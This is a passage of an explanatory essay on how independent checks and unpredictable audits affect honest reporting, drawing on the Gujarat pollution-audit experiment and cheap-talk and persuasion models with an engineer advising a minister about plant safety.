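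The best evidence that unpredictable checks can change behaviour comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. Audits often cost less than taking the readings would have, so some auditors were probably making up the readings. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 29 per cent of audits had falsely reported a reading within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

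For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. If an auditor invented ten readings, there was an 89 per cent chance that the engineers would repeat at least one. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

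The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the random visits, because Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together. The visits alone might have achieved much less if the plants could still have dismissed an honest auditor.

### Advice to someone with her own gauge

The calculations so far leave out what the engineer tells the minister. That may also change, possibly for the worse, if she has her own gauge.

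Economists usually begin with *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, an expert knows the facts, wants a somewhat different decision from the one best for the decision-maker, and can say anything at no cost ("cheap talk"). Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert will credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a plant needs repairs costing anything from 0 to 100 million, with every amount equally likely. The engineer knows the cost and always wants the minister to spend 10 million more than that. The minister can't believe an exact figure from him, because he would inflate it. But she can believe him if he says only whether the cost is above or below 30 million, and she spends the middle of that range, 65 or 15 million. If the true cost is 30 million, he wants her to spend 40 million, which is halfway between 15 and 65,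 so he gains nothing by lying about which side of 30 million the cost is on. If he wanted her to overspend by 25 million or more, no dividing line would work, and he could tell her nothing she could believe.

*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives the decision-maker her own instrument. In one example, put in terms of the plant, the repairs cost 0, 50 or 100 million, and the engineer wants the minister to spend 33 million more than that. Without an instrument, she can still believe him about whether the plant needs any repairs. If he says it does, she spends 75 million. When it needs none, he would rather she spent nothing than 75 million, so he tells the truth.

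Now she gets an instrument that is right 70 per cent of the time. If he falsely claims that the plant needs repairs, she checks her own reading and cuts her spending to 50 or 65 million. He prefers either to nothing, so he would now lie, and she can no longer believe him. She has only the instrument to rely on, and her typical error rises from about 20 million to 27 million. She would do better to promise not to look at it, but once he has spoken she will always want to look.

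Ishida and Shimizu's *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (2012) found the opposite with a different instrument. It shows either the exact true value or a random number, and the decision-maker can't tell which. If the engineer's claim doesn't match her reading, she assumes the instrument has failed and relies on him completely. If he exaggerates, she then spends more than even he wanted, so he has a reason to be honest. In their model, an engineer who wanted 25 million too much could tell her something useful once she had such an instrument.

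The effect of a gauge on advice therefore depends partly on how the gauge fails. The first result applies to an instrument whose small errors are more common than large ones, and the second to one that works perfectly or not at all. The effect also depends on whether the expert has a reason to avoid being caught lying. Moreno de Barreda cites earlier work by Olszewski in which the expert wants to seem honest, so a decision-maker who can check his claims gets better advice. A chief engineer who could lose his job for a false report is probably closer to that model than to cheap talk.

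A report that both the engineer and the minister can read may also change what he is willing to tell her. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) shows that such a report can widen or narrow the conflict between expert and decision-maker. Suppose the engineer would spend more than the minister on protection against earthquakes. A public report that raises the expected earthquake risk could increase the gap between what each would spend from 10 to 25 million, and he could then tell her nothing credible about the other repairs.

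### When the adviser can influence the gauge

In all these models the adviser can't alter the decision-maker's own information. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the earlier theory into two groups, one in which experts can withhold information but not lie and one in which they can say anything. A trustworthy gauge moves the engineer some way from the second group towards the first. If he can secretly falsify its readings, he can say anything again, while the minister still believes the gauge limits what he can say.

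An expert won't always want to keep extra information from the decision-maker. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) gives an example in which such information benefits the expert. But an engineer who is hiding that a plant is unsafe gains nothing from a gauge that would reveal it.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a decision-maker who knows how likely interference is. A national leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm makes a large investment only if it thinks a good economy is at least 75 per cent likely. If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a report that is right only three times in four. Good news is then just convincing enough for a large investment, and the firm's expected profit is no higher than without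 the report.

If there is a 1 in 3 chance that the leader can secretly dictate the result, the firm no longer trusts good news from such a vague report. The leader therefore commissions a completely accurate one, and the firm's expected profit rises from a quarter to a third of what a large investment earns in a good economy. If the chance of interference is any higher, even good news from an accurate report cannot persuade the firm to make a large investment.

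Suspicion can therefore improve the information people get, up to a point. But the firm benefits only because it knows the odds and the leader knows it does. A minister who wrongly trusts her software gives nobody a reason to commission a better gauge.

A test's designer can also make falsification less worthwhile. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) recommends a stricter standard than safety requires. Suppose a tank is safe up to 10 bar, and a manager would understate its pressure by at most 2 bar to get approval. If the inspector approves only readings of 8 bar or less, a manager whose tank is at 11 bar would have to understate the pressure by 3 bar, which isn't worth it to him. A manager whose tank is at 9.5 bar would still understate it by 1.5 bar, but that tank is safe, so approving it does no harm.

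This depends on big lies being harder to pull off than small ones. That may be true of cotton in an air sampler, but someone who can edit a calibration table can usually subtract 3 bar as easily as 1. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that if falsification is effortless, a test is informative only if the decision-maker has some way to detect falsification. Easier checking can also change what people try to hide. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) presents a model in which easier verification leads the sender to release less informative signals and, beyond certain thresholds, to resort to manipulation.

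### Objections to relying on independent readings

People need instruments to detect many quantities, but an instrument's reading can still be independent as long as it doesn't pass through the suspect component. The satellites in Zou's study were far more complicated than the monitors on the ground, but local polluters couldn't reach them. The instrument can also be crude. A hand gauge that is wrong one time in five would still cut the risk in the plant example from 2.7 to 0.7 per cent. For a few quantities, such as the isotopes in a warhead, no simple instrument exists, and the decision-maker has to choose whose complicated instrument to trust.

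The consequences of a lie may come too late, or people may blame them on something else. Suppose a falsified gauge makes a pump three times as likely to fail. A manager who put the chance of falsification at 1 per cent before the pump failed should put it at only about 3 per cent afterwards, so he can reasonably blame the pump.

Staff can get stronger evidence by causing a small consequence, for example by letting a measured amount of gas out of the tank and watching the display. This has the same strengths and limits as the secret test signals that reveal a replay. A rare disaster may also have no small version that is safe to try.

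An adviser can also mislead without falsifying anything, by choosing what to measure. Suppose the engineer places a gauge where it gives no false alarms but misses the fault at 21 per cent of unsafe plants. If it finds no fault, the risk falls from 20 to 5 per cent, just low enough for the minister to keep the plant open. Every reading is true, but the gauge is worth nothing to her because she still loses 50 million on average, the same as if she had closed the plant without measuring anything. A perfect test would have reduced her expected loss to 10 million.

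She cannot always prevent this by letting him run whatever tests he likes and assuming the worst if he withholds the results. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that he can do just as well under those conditions, provided he can always run at least one test and she has a response he never prefers, such as closing the plant. She does better to have someone else choose the test and where to put the gauge.

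An adviser can also describe a true result in a way that hides something. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) finds that people who can't lie may still be vague when the decision-maker has only a few options. A manager whose tank is at 8 bar loses nothing by reporting "below 10", so a manager at 9.9 can say the same without arousing suspicion. The minister can solve that problem by asking for the number, but she can't use a gauge to check the engineer's claim that 11 bar is harmless because the limit is too cautious. She needs a second expert for that, preferably one who doesn't work for the plant.

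If the minister ignored every reading, she would be back to a 20 per cent risk and would close the plant, although four out of five such plants are safe. A saboteur might be satisfied with the closure. Instead, the minister can count the readings that share software as roughly one reading, however many there are, and spend the money for a tenth gauge on sending someone to the tank at a time the manager can't predict.
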